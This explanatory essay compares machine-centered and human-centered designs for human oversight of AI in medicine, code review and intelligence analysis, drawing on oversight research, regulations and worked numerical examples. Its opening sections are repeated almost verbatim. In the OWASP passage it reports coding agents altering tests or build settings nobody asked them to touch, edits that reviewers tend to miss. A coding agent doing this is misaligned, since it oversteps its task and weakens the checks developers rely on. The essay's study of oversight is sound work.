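# Human-centered and machine-centered designs for overseeing AI: evidence from medicine, code review and intelligence analysis

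## Two starting points for designing human oversight

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change what it does or what results from it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition, and most laws and professional rules on oversight would fit it. The definition is broad enough to include both a doctor who clicks "approve" under a program's diagnosis and a doctor who makes her own diagnosis, reads the program's objection to it, and decides whether the objection has merit.

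The two doctors work within different designs. A machine-centered design starts from the AI's workflow, and the designer asks where a person should approve or correct the AI's output. A human-centered design starts from a decision that a person must answer for, and the designer asks what evidence, criticism or second reading from an AI would help that person make it. Hospitals, software companies and intelligence agencies use both, often within one product.

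### One patient, two designs

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman comes to a clinic after six weeks of breathlessness on the stairs. She smoked for thirty years, and her record lists chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Her ankles are swollen. When the doctor asks how she sleeps, she mentions that she now needs three pillows. She has heart failure. An AI that has her record but not her remark about the pillows attributes the breathlessness to worsening COPD.

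In a machine-centered design the visit might run like this:

1. Before the doctor enters the room, the software processes the record and the nurse's intake notes.
2. It issues a diagnosis of worsening COPD, with a confidence score, a draft note and a prescription for a stronger inhaler.
3. The doctor opens the file and finds the draft waiting, with buttons to accept, edit or reject it.
4. She examines the patient with the draft in mind (or, on a bad afternoon, skims it) and presses a button.
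5. The software logs her choice. The vendor counts how often doctors override the output and may use their corrections to retrain the model.

In a human-centered design:

1. The doctor talks to the patient and examines her, and the pillows come up.
2. She records a diagnosis and her main reasons before the software displays anything.
3. The software compares her entry with the record. If it finds no conflict it shows nothing, or perhaps lists a test nobody has ordered. If it finds one, it displays an objection and the evidence for it.
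4. She keeps or changes her diagnosis and writes a line on why.
5. Some months later the clinic checks which diagnoses held up, and whether the changes that followed an objection were mostly for the better.

The AI makes the same error in both sequences, but the doctor has to handle it differently. In the machine-centered visit, she has to find the mistake in a draft that reads well and omits the fact that would expose it. In the human-centered visit, she has already written "heart failure" and has to hold to it when the software wrongly objects, citing thirty years of smoking and asking why COPD would not explain everything. But if she forgets to ask about sleep and writes down COPD herself, the software agrees and raises no objection, which looks like confirmation of her mistaken diagnosis.

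### Five features that tell the designs apart

Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI announced a conference on these questions in *AI in the Loop* (2022). In the announcement, the bioengineer Russ Altman expected speakers to disagree about whether "human-centered" can be reduced to design principles that engineers could follow or must be judged case by case. Five features give outsiders at least a partial way to check whether a design is human-centered.

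| Feature | Machine-centered design | Human-centered design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object of review | The AI's output | The person's own draft or decision |
| Who judges first | The AI | Usually the person |
| Trigger for human attention | A checkpoint, a low confidence score or an alert in the AI's workflow | The case itself, because the person is responsible for it |
| Form of the AI's help | A finished answer to accept, edit or reject | Evidence, criticism or a second reading |
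| What the organization measures | The AI's accuracy, override rates, time per approval | The quality of the final decision, its consequences, and the person's part in it |

Work is AI-first if the person sees the AI's answer before or while forming their own, and human-first if the person records a judgment before seeing it. The important machine-centered trigger for attention is triage, in which the AI sorts cases and so decides how much human attention each one gets. Sterz and colleagues describe a variant in which the AI proposes a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has several answers, a person chooses among them. If it has only one, the system acts on it alone, so the person never sees the cases in which that answer is wrong.

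In a safety-net design, the person judges every case first, and the AI alerts them afterwards only if it disagrees. In a critique design, the AI comments on the person's own draft or decision without first making a recommendation. The steroid example below uses this design.

Real systems mix features of the two designs. An AI may pick two hundred reports out of twenty thousand for an intelligence analyst to read, which is triage. She may then write her own assessment and have a different AI challenge her argument, which is human-centered. Similarly, a programmer may review an AI-written code change unaided before opening an AI reviewer's comments on it. The programmer is reviewing machine output, but the order and form of the help are human-centered.

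Whether the person or the AI goes first is the easiest feature to observe and to manipulate in an experiment, but it doesn't determine the rest of the design. Before the visit, the clinic's software could display every past test result that bears on breathlessness and list two explanations worth ruling out, leaving the diagnosis blank. The AI would have gone first, but the doctor would still have to make the diagnosis. Alternatively, the clinic could make her type a diagnosis, then replace it with the AI's by default and ask her to justify any departure to a supervisor. Going first would then give her little influence over the result. An experiment that varies only who answers first is therefore good evidence about one row of the table, but rather indirect evidence about the other four.

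### Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop

Computer scientists draw a related distinction. Engineers use "human-in-the-loop" for almost any system that involves a person. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) argues that this label is wrong for many of these systems. The paper defines a human-in-the-loop system as one in which the AI runs the decision process and people supply labels, advice or corrections. If a person makes the decisions and the AI supports them, the system is AI-in-the-loop. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine removing the AI. An AI-in-the-loop system would still exist, but it would be slower or less effective.

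They give an example of each. In the human-in-the-loop example, a video site recommends content and a user flags something unsuitable. The program takes the flag into account but still decides what to show next. In the AI-in-the-loop example, a physician treating a diabetic patient for a knee injury prescribes oral steroids for the pain. The AI points out the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She may reply that the pain is acute and relieving it matters more, or she may realize that the patient never told her about the diabetes and change the prescription. This second example is also a fairly pure critique design.

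Natarajan and colleagues separate the two types by control, source of bias and evaluation. Their point about evaluation is the most useful in practice. Accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of deserving cases that got one) are reasonable measures for a system the AI controls. For a system a person controls, they want evidence about the person and about final goals such as patients' health. They also consider it essential to test such a system with ablation studies, which remove one component and observe what changes in the whole. Their account of bias is harder to use. In one passage, they describe the biases of human experts as a leading problem for human-in-the-loop systems, and biased models and data as the main problem for AI-in-the-loop systems. In the closing discussion, however, they say AI-in-the-loop systems have the added problem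 of people misreading the output. Both could be true, since a person can introduce bias as an adviser or as a reader, but then bias does little to distinguish the two types.

In their view, the two types are nested. Checking a prescription for drug interactions is a well-defined problem and suits automation with human correction. General diagnosis includes that problem and many vaguer ones, and needs a person in charge. Similarly, in software engineering, a person decides what to build and how, while a program scans the code for known vulnerabilities. A hospital's system can therefore count as either type, depending on how much of the hospital's work one considers.

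Human-in-the-loop corresponds roughly to machine-centered design, and AI-in-the-loop to human-centered design, but the match is not exact. One of the paper's examples of AI-in-the-loop work is treatment planning, in which the AI generates a set of candidate plans and the physician selects and tailors one. The physician has control, so the label fits, but the AI still goes first and provides finished answers. The doctor with the COPD draft also has control, in the formal sense that she may reject anything. Asking who holds control is a good way to recognize a video recommender, but it does not distinguish among designs in which a professional always makes the final decision, which include most designs in medicine, code review and intelligence analysis.

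Natarajan and colleagues also suggest that current foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, are easier to use in a human-in-the-loop setup, where the person is reduced to giving a thumbs up or down. I think this has more to do with the interfaces than with the models.

### What the responsible person answers for

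## Two starting points for designing human oversight

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change its behavior or the effects of that behavior. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition. It is broad enough to include both a doctor who clicks "approve" under a program's diagnosis and a doctor who makes her own diagnosis, reads the program's objection to it, and decides whether the objection has merit.

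A machine-centered design starts from the AI's workflow, and the designer looks for the point at which a person should approve or correct the system's output. A human-centered design starts from a decision that a person must answer for, and the designer asks what evidence, criticism or second reading from an AI would help that person make it. Medicine, code review and intelligence analysis can all use both designs, sometimes within one product.

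### One patient, two designs

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman comes to an outpatient clinic after six weeks of breathlessness on the stairs. She smoked for thirty years, and her record lists chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Her ankles are swollen. When the doctor asks how she sleeps, she says she now needs three pillows. She has heart failure, but the AI has only her record, not her remark about the pillows, and attributes the breathlessness to worsening COPD.

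In a machine-centered design the visit might run like this:

1. Before the doctor enters the room, the software processes the record and the nurse's intake notes.
2. It issues a diagnosis of worsening COPD, with a confidence score, a draft note and a prescription for a stronger inhaler.
3. The doctor opens the file and finds the draft waiting, with buttons to accept, edit or reject it.
4. She examines the patient with the draft in mind (or, on a bad afternoon, skims it) and presses a button.
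5. The software logs her choice. The vendor counts how often doctors override the output and may use their corrections to retrain the model.

In a human-centered design:

1. The doctor talks to the patient and examines her, and the pillows come up.
2. She records a diagnosis and her main reasons before the software displays anything.
3. The software compares her entry with the record. If it finds no conflict it shows nothing, or perhaps lists a test nobody has ordered. If it finds one, it displays an objection and the evidence for it.
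4. She keeps or changes her diagnosis and writes a line on why.
5. Some months later the clinic checks which diagnoses held up, and whether the changes that followed an objection were mostly for the better.

The AI makes the same error in both sequences, but the doctor has to deal with it differently. In the machine-centered visit, she has to find the mistake in a draft that reads well and leaves out the fact that would expose it. In the human-centered visit, she has already written "heart failure" and has to hold to it when the software wrongly objects that COPD could explain everything, given the patient's thirty years of smoking. The human-centered visit can also go wrong if the doctor forgets to ask about sleep and writes down COPD herself. The software then raises no objection, which looks like confirmation.

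### Five features that tell the designs apart

*AI in the Loop* (2022), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), announced a conference on whether people or machines should be in charge. In it, the bioengineer Russ Altman expected speakers to disagree about whether "human-centered" has a clear definition that engineers could build to or needs judging case by case. Five features provide at least part of a definition that an outsider could check.

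| Feature | Machine-centered design | Human-centered design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object of review | The AI's output | The person's own draft or decision |
| Who judges first | The AI | Usually the person |
| Trigger for human attention | A checkpoint, a low confidence score or an alert in the AI's workflow | The case itself, because the person is responsible for it |
| Form of the AI's help | A finished answer to accept, edit or reject | Evidence, criticism or a second reading |
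| What the organization measures | The AI's accuracy, override rates, time per approval | The quality of the final decision, its consequences, and the person's part in it |

An order of work is AI-first if the person sees the AI's answer before or while forming their own, and human-first if the person records a judgment before seeing it. The important machine-centered arrangement for triggering human attention is triage, in which the AI sorts cases and so determines which ones get human attention, and how much. Sterz and colleagues describe a variant in which the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has several members, a person chooses among them. If it has only one, the system acts alone, so the person never sees the cases in which the AI was confidently wrong.

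In a safety-net design, the person judges every case first, and the AI alerts them only if its assessment differs from theirs. In a critique design, the AI comments on the person's draft or decision without first making a recommendation.

Real systems mix human-centered and machine-centered features. One AI may pick two hundred reports out of twenty thousand for an intelligence analyst to read, which is triage. She may then write her own assessment and have a different AI attack the argument, which is human-centered. A programmer may review an AI-written code change unaided before opening an AI reviewer's comments on it. The programmer is reviewing machine output, as in a machine-centered design, but the order of the steps and the form of help are human-centered.

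The order in which the person and the AI answer is the easiest feature to observe and to manipulate in an experiment, but it is only one part of the design. Suppose the clinic's software, before the visit, displays every past test result that bears on breathlessness and lists two explanations worth ruling out, but leaves the diagnosis blank. The doctor still has to make the judgment, even though the AI has gone first. Now suppose the clinic makes her type a diagnosis, then replaces it with the AI's by default and asks her to justify any departure to a supervisor. Going first then makes little difference. An experiment that varies only who answers first is good evidence about one row of the table, and rather indirect evidence about the other four.

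### Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop

Computer scientists make a related distinction. Engineers call almost any system that involves a person "human-in-the-loop", but *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) argues that the label is wrong for many of these systems. It defines a human-in-the-loop system as one in which the AI runs the decision process and people supply labels, advice or corrections. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decisions with support from the AI. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine removing the AI. An AI-in-the-loop system would still exist, but it would be slower or less effective.

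They give an example of each. In the first, a video site recommends content and a user flags something unsuitable. The program takes the flag into account but still decides what to show next, so this is human-in-the-loop. In the second, a physician treating a diabetic patient for a knee injury prescribes oral steroids for the pain. The AI points out the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She may reply that the pain is acute and relieving it matters more, or realize that the patient never told her about the diabetes and change the prescription. This is AI-in-the-loop, and also a fairly pure critique design.

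Natarajan and colleagues separate the two types by who controls the system, where bias comes from and how the system is evaluated. The difference in evaluation matters most in practice. Accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of cases deserving a flag that got one) are reasonable measures for a system the AI controls. For a system a person controls, they want evidence about the person and about final goals such as patients' health. They also consider it essential to run ablation studies on these systems, which test how the whole changes when one component is removed.

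Their account of bias is harder to use. In one passage, they treat the biases of human experts as a leading problem for human-in-the-loop systems, and biased models and data as the main problem for AI-in-the-loop systems. In the closing discussion, they say AI-in-the-loop systems have the added problem of people misreading the output. Both could be true, since people can introduce bias when they advise a system or when they interpret its output, but then bias does little to distinguish the two types.

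In their view, one type of design can contain the other. Checking a prescription for drug interactions is a well-defined problem and suits automation with human correction. General diagnosis includes that problem and many vaguer ones, and needs a person in charge. Software engineering has the same structure, with people making the engineering decisions and a program scanning the code for vulnerabilities. A hospital's system can therefore count as either type, depending on how much of its work one considers.

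Human-in-the-loop corresponds roughly to machine-centered design, and AI-in-the-loop to human-centered design, but the match sometimes fails. One example given of AI-in-the-loop work is treatment planning, in which the AI generates candidate plans and the physician selects and tailors one. The label fits because the physician has control, yet the AI goes first and provides finished answers. The doctor with the COPD draft also has formal control, since she may reject anything. Asking who holds control helps recognize a video recommender, but it does not distinguish between designs in which a professional always has the last word.

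Natarajan and colleagues also suggest that current foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, fit more easily into human-in-the-loop use, in which the person mostly approves or rejects the model's output. This may have more to do with interfaces than with the models, since the same chatbot can criticize a doctor's draft as easily as write one.

### What the responsible person answers for

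A clinician answers for a diagnosis or a treatment decision about an individual patient. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which programs fall outside that regulation. The guidance dates from 29 January 2026, is nonbinding, and concerns software more than doctors. It is still a useful official statement of what a program should leave to the clinician. To escape device regulation, a program must meet four criteria:

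- It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations about it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she relies on her own judgment and not primarily on the software.

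For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what data the program needs, how it works, and how well it did in validation studies. It also recommends that the output point out any missing or unexpected data for the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review this information.

The standard sounds human-centered, but it permits workflows that are not, because none of the four criteria concerns whether the professional or the software judges first. In one of the agency's examples, a program may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, and a professional then reviews, revises and finalizes it. A specific diagnostic output strictly fails the third criterion, but the agency has chosen not to enforce its device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate.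 The COPD software would have trouble qualifying for this exception, since heart failure was never an improbable alternative.

The corresponding European text, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Most of these are things a person does with output the system has already produced, so the article reads most naturally as a specification for machine-centered design, although a human-centered system could satisfy it.

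Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Ordinary code review is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts AI used only for national security, so among the three fields Article 14 matters almost only for medicine.

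In software, people answer for individual changes to the code. An author submits a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the shared codebase. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers then inspect the change and comment on particular lines, the author revises it, and the reviewers accept it, reject it or wait for another round. Teams do this to find defects, but also to spread knowledge of the code and share ownership of it.

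Organizations disagree about what approval means when an AI wrote the code. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for programmers, requires every AI-generated change to have a human owner who is responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance. Under this guidance, approval means that a developer has reviewed and understood the change, and an AI reviewer's approval is no substitute. The company StrongDM, by contrast, gives its coding agents this rule, quoted by Newman and colleagues: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

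Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a widely used Linux operating system, voted on AI contributions in August 2026. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) list nine options, including an outright ban. The winner, as Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* reported, was "Responsible Use of Generative AI". Under the adopted text, quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, contributors remain responsible and are expected to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it. They are encouraged, but not required, to disclose AI use. Newman and colleagues cite OWASP and Debian together as requiring human review of all pull requests. That seems slightly overstated for Debian, because the quoted passage gives the duty to review to the contributor, not to a second person.

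An intelligence analyst is accountable for judgments that events may never confirm or refute, so the US rules focus on how she reaches them. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, sets standards for analysis across the US intelligence agencies. The analyst must describe the quality and credibility of her sources, explain her uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. The directive also ties phrases to probabilities, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. An analyst who signs an AI-drafted assessment is responsible for meeting these standards even though she did not do the reasoning. If the draft uses "likely", she needs to know why the probability is above 55 percent. The standards do not prescribe an order of work, but a critique design clearly fits the requirement to consider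 alternatives.

Having a duty to oversee a system does not ensure that a person can carry it out. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions. In the COPD visit, the reject button gives the doctor causal power. Epistemic access depends on whether the doctor asks about sleep. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which the doctor may have lost by the fortieth draft of the day. A clinic that pays by the number of visits does not encourage fitting intentions.

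### Automation bias, anchoring and two measures

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her to. Accepting the COPD draft would be an error of commission. Missing the heart failure because she relied on the AI to flag it, and it didn't, would be an error of omission. Automation bias can therefore still occur in a human-first order. According to the guidance, urgency makes it worse because the user has no time to weigh other information.

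Anchoring happens when the first answer people see pulls their final answer toward it. It doesn't require trust in the machine, so a doctor who thinks poorly of the software may still start from its suggestion of COPD and adjust too little. OWASP's cheat sheet describes a version of this in code review. Coding agents often alter files nobody asked them to touch, such as tests or build settings, and reviewers anchored on the requested change miss the extra edits. The cheat sheet ranks this as the most common review failure with coding agents but gives no figures. Recording one's own answer first removes the AI's answer as an anchor, but that recorded answer can also become an anchor and lead the reviewer to give a good objection too little weight.

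Two measures capture most of what people mean when they ask whether oversight works. The AI-error catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that do not end in a wrong final decision. Final accuracy is the share of final decisions, made by person and AI together, that are correct. The catch rate depends on the final decision, not on whether the person noticed the AI's error. If the doctor rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis of COPD but writes down asthma, which is also wrong, the error does not count as caught. If she had correctly settled on heart failure before the AI objected, and ignores the objection, the error counts as caught even though she never looked for it. In a critique design, the AI's failure to object to a wrong diagnosis should also count as a wrong output, because otherwise the catch rate leaves out errors of omission.

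The two measures can move in opposite directions because a reviewer who overturns more of the AI's errors will often overturn more of its correct answers too. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate, and *k* the share of the AI's correct outputs that survive into a correct final decision. Then

final accuracy = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A trusting reviewer catches 20 of the 100 errors but changes 9 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones, so final accuracy is 91.1%. A suspicious reviewer catches 60 errors but spoils 90 correct answers, so final accuracy is 87%, lower than the AI's 90% without review. With an AI this accurate, spoiling one more percent of the correct answers cancels the benefit of raising the catch rate by nine percentage points. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, it cancels the benefit of raising the catch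 rate by 99 points.

A better AI can also lower the catch rate while raising final accuracy, even if the reviewer is just as suspicious as before. If the AI is right in 970 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer catches 3 of its 30 subtle errors without overturning any correct answers, the catch rate drops to 10% and final accuracy rises to 97.3%. This makes it hard to compare catch rates from studies that used different AIs.

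Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is. A clinic might sensibly prefer the suspicious reviewer, with her 87%, if the extra errors she catches are missed heart failures and the correct answers she wrongly changes lead at worst to an unnecessary blood test.

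## Theory: what each design is expected to do

By 1951, psychologists were arguing about whether people should check machines or the other way around. The arguments for both designs come largely from that debate, which began in air traffic control and spread to chemical plants and hospitals, and later to present-day AI.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led a group of ten psychologists who wrote a research plan for American air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). They asked which tasks in such a system should go to people and which to machines. They thought people were better at detecting faint signals (such as a match flaring fifteen miles away on a dark night), recognizing familiar things under new conditions, improvising, drawing on old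 experience in a new emergency, and reasoning from particular facts to a general principle. They thought machines were better at acting quickly, applying force, doing routine work, calculating, storing information for a short time, and doing several things at once.

Engineers still call this kind of comparison a "Fitts list". A designer who follows it literally automates whatever the machine does better and leaves the rest to a person, which is close to the reasoning behind a machine-centered design. The group warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Machines have since taken over much of what the list said people did better, including much of the recognition, so a design based on the list leaves people with less to do each decade.

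In the same chapter, the group also argued against using people as checkers. They described four possible systems: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control with good data and displays. They doubted that the human monitor would work well. People become bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency. They concluded that "in general machines should monitor humans". For example, equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

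A safety net has this structure, since the person acts and the machine flags possible errors. The aircraft example is easier than medical diagnosis, because a machine can detect two aircraft in one block almost with certainty, while an AI that flags a diagnosis as wrong may itself be wrong.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer division. They split work into gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and doing it, and each stage could have its own level of automation. Their ten-level scale for decisions runs from a computer that offers no help, through one that suggests an answer and acts if the person approves, to one that acts and ignores the person. The clinic software that drafts a COPD diagnosis automates the analysis and most of the decision. A human-centered design can automate just as much of the information-gathering while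 leaving the decision to the doctor. The scale is less useful for describing a critic, because it measures how much the machine does but not whether it does so before or after the person decides.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial processes, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can enlarge the problems designers hope it will remove. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

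Automation makes it harder both to take over a process and to monitor it. An operator who takes over needs skills that fade without use, and needs them when the process is behaving strangely and demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs a current picture of the process. Operators in manual plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form one. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can press an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

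Bainbridge's most serious objection would apply even to a perfectly attentive operator. Suppose a company installs a computer because its judgment is better than the operator's, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the two disagree, it is unclear whose decision should stand. She called this checking "an impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions look broadly acceptable.

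Bainbridge's objection is strongest where the person has no evidence that the computer lacks. It applies almost in full if a radiologist and an AI have only the same image and the AI reads it better. But a person with extra evidence can usefully check a machine that is more accurate than they are. The doctor in the COPD case had heard about the three pillows, and a code reviewer may know that a customer depends on odd behavior that no test covers. The vigilance studies apply less directly, since a doctor approving drafts isn't watching a still dial, although finding one bad draft among fifty good ones is a similar problem.

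Bainbridge also considered computers that intervene in human decisions. She preferred that they check the effects of an operator's actions rather than the steps, because checking effects doesn't presume a particular strategy. An AI that critiques a doctor's plan can likewise check the plan's effects. But she also described a study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A doctor who makes her own diagnosis and then reads an AI's objections also has to both decide and check.

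Bainbridge described an irony as a solution that makes the problem worse. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply this idea to human factors engineering, pointing to its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. Adding oversight can also make the problem worse, because each new sign-off takes attention from the others.

### From the oracle to the critic

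Doctors and programmers at the University of Pittsburgh began work in the early 1970s on INTERNIST-1, a program that took a full description of a patient and worked toward one or more diagnoses. It performed impressively on difficult published cases, but it was hard to use. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a case typically took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes. The clinician had to translate the case into terms from a vocabulary of 5,000 findings, enter them, and watch the program work. INTERNIST-1 also ran on a research computer at Stanford that few people could access. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few, if any, such programs had an active role as consultants to physicians.

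Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie called the old approach the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor gives the machine the facts and waits for its answer. Their 1990 paper, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blamed this ambitious model for the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. Miller later justified abandoning it on the grounds that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case.

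The successor program, QMR, ran on a desktop computer and returned results in seconds or minutes. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the change as a move to a more interactive approach under the user's control. One QMR function assessed a doctor's proposed diagnosis by listing the findings it explained, the expected findings the patient lacked, and the findings nobody had mentioned that were worth checking next. If the doctor in the clinic had typed "heart failure" without asking about sleep, the last group might have prompted her to ask.

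Miller and Masarie's complaint was about acceptance, so it is weak evidence that critics lead to better diagnoses than oracles. Some of the practical objections no longer apply, because a current language model can read a record written in ordinary prose within seconds.

Other developers designed critics from the start. In the early 1980s, Perry Miller at Yale built ATTENDING, which commented on an anesthetist's proposed plan for a patient, including its risks and alternatives. A technical report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defense research center, recommends critics for open-ended fields, where encoding complete knowledge is impractical, and for users unwilling to give up the decision. A critic can be useful even with limited knowledge. For example, a program that contains only information about drug interactions cannot plan a treatment, but it can flag a dangerous combination.

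A critic can also comment before the person has finished. The dissertation *Critiquing* (1996) describes TraumaTIQ, a program that evaluated doctors' plans during trauma care so that it could intervene before an error caused harm. The program's agreement with expert judges was significantly related to the judges' agreement with each other. This suggests the critiques were sensible, but it doesn't show whether patients did better.

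Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues ran a more direct test in a 1999 study of blood-bank technologists, who identify antibodies in patients' blood before transfusions. Technologists who received a program's critiques made fewer errors than those without them. The study is good evidence that criticism can help, but it did not compare a critic with a program that gives its own answer first.

The most recent version of the idea is "evaluative AI", which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in the 2023 paper *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* He objected to systems that recommend an answer and then explain it, because people may accept or reject the recommendation without engaging with the explanation. An evaluative AI would supply evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering, without recommending one. For the breathless patient, it might list her smoking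 as evidence for COPD and her swollen ankles as evidence against it, then do the same for heart failure.

This design is human-centered but not strictly human-first, since the doctor may see the evidence before committing to an answer. The evidence takes longer to read than a single diagnosis, and the doctor has to weigh it even when the AI would do that better.

### The best case for each design

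The first argument for a machine-centered design is accuracy. If the AI is right more often than the person, a process that begins with the person's judgment will carry some avoidable human errors into the final decision. People's attention is also scarce. A hospital with too few radiologists would do better to have them focus on the doubtful scans than divide their time evenly, provided the AI can identify which scans are doubtful. Finally, checking work often takes less time than doing it. A programmer can sometimes test in a minute a change that would have taken a day to write.

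These expectations depend on the task. Checking takes little effort when the mistake is visible in the output, but to check the COPD draft, the doctor has to examine the patient anyway. Bainbridge also noted that if people are to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even when these are less efficient.

Triage can also waste attention. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses an incident at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, when two men allegedly brought firearms past an AI scanner and the staff who searched the people it flagged. Early accounts suggested human error. Chiodo and colleagues think the staff may have been tired and may have lost faith in a scanner whose alarms were overwhelmingly false.

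The case for a human-centered design rests on independent judgment. If a doctor and an AI make different mistakes, their disagreements show which cases need another look. Some of these disagreements are lost when the doctor starts from the AI's answer. The benefit is also smaller if both tend to miss the same diseases, which is plausible when they learned from the same literature.

There is also a moral argument that people cannot answer for decisions they did not make. Someone who approves a machine's draft may have only the machine's reasons to offer, or reasons invented afterwards. The argument is too strong as a general rule, because senior doctors answer for their juniors' diagnoses and editors answer for articles they did not write. But they can question the junior or the reporter, decide how closely to supervise, and stop assigning work to someone unreliable. A doctor reviewing the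 output of software her hospital bought usually has much less control, so the argument is stronger in her case.

### A numerical example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how each design can do better than the other on a different measure. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 10%, a person working alone is wrong in 25%, and their errors are independent.

In the AI-first design, the reviewer corrects 30% of the AI's 100 errors and wrongly changes 2% of its 900 correct answers. That leaves 70 errors and adds 18 new ones, for a final error rate of 8.8%.

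In the human-first design, the person answers and the AI then challenges any answer that differs from its own. The person accepts 60% of correct challenges and 20% of wrong ones. If the person and the AI are both wrong, the final decision is assumed to be wrong too.

| Initial answers | Cases | Final errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 675 | 0 |
| Only the person wrong | 225 | 90 |
| Only the AI wrong | 75 | 15 |
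| Both wrong | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 |

The final error rate is 13%, which is worse than both the AI-first result and the AI alone. But the AI-error catch rate is 60%, twice the AI-first rate, because the person starts with the right answer in 75 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong and keeps it in 60 of them.

Most of the final errors in the human-first design come from the 90 cases in which the AI correctly objected and the person refused to change. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the person's error rate, *p* the share of correct challenges accepted, and *q* the share of wrong challenges to which the person yields. Then

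final error = (1 − *e*) × *h* × (1 − *p*) + *e* × (1 − *h*) × *q* + *e* × *h*.

With the other numbers fixed, human-first has the lower error rate once *p* exceeds about 79%. But it is hard to raise *p* without also raising *q*. If the person accepts 79% of correct challenges but now also accepts 40% of wrong ones, the final error rate is 10.2%, which is still higher than with AI-first.

The person must be good at telling the AI's wrong challenges from its correct ones even to beat the AI alone. In this example, the AI is right in three out of four disagreements, so the person has to reject wrong challenges at more than three times the rate at which they reject correct ones. In the original example, they reject 80% of wrong challenges and 40% of correct ones, which is only twice the rate.

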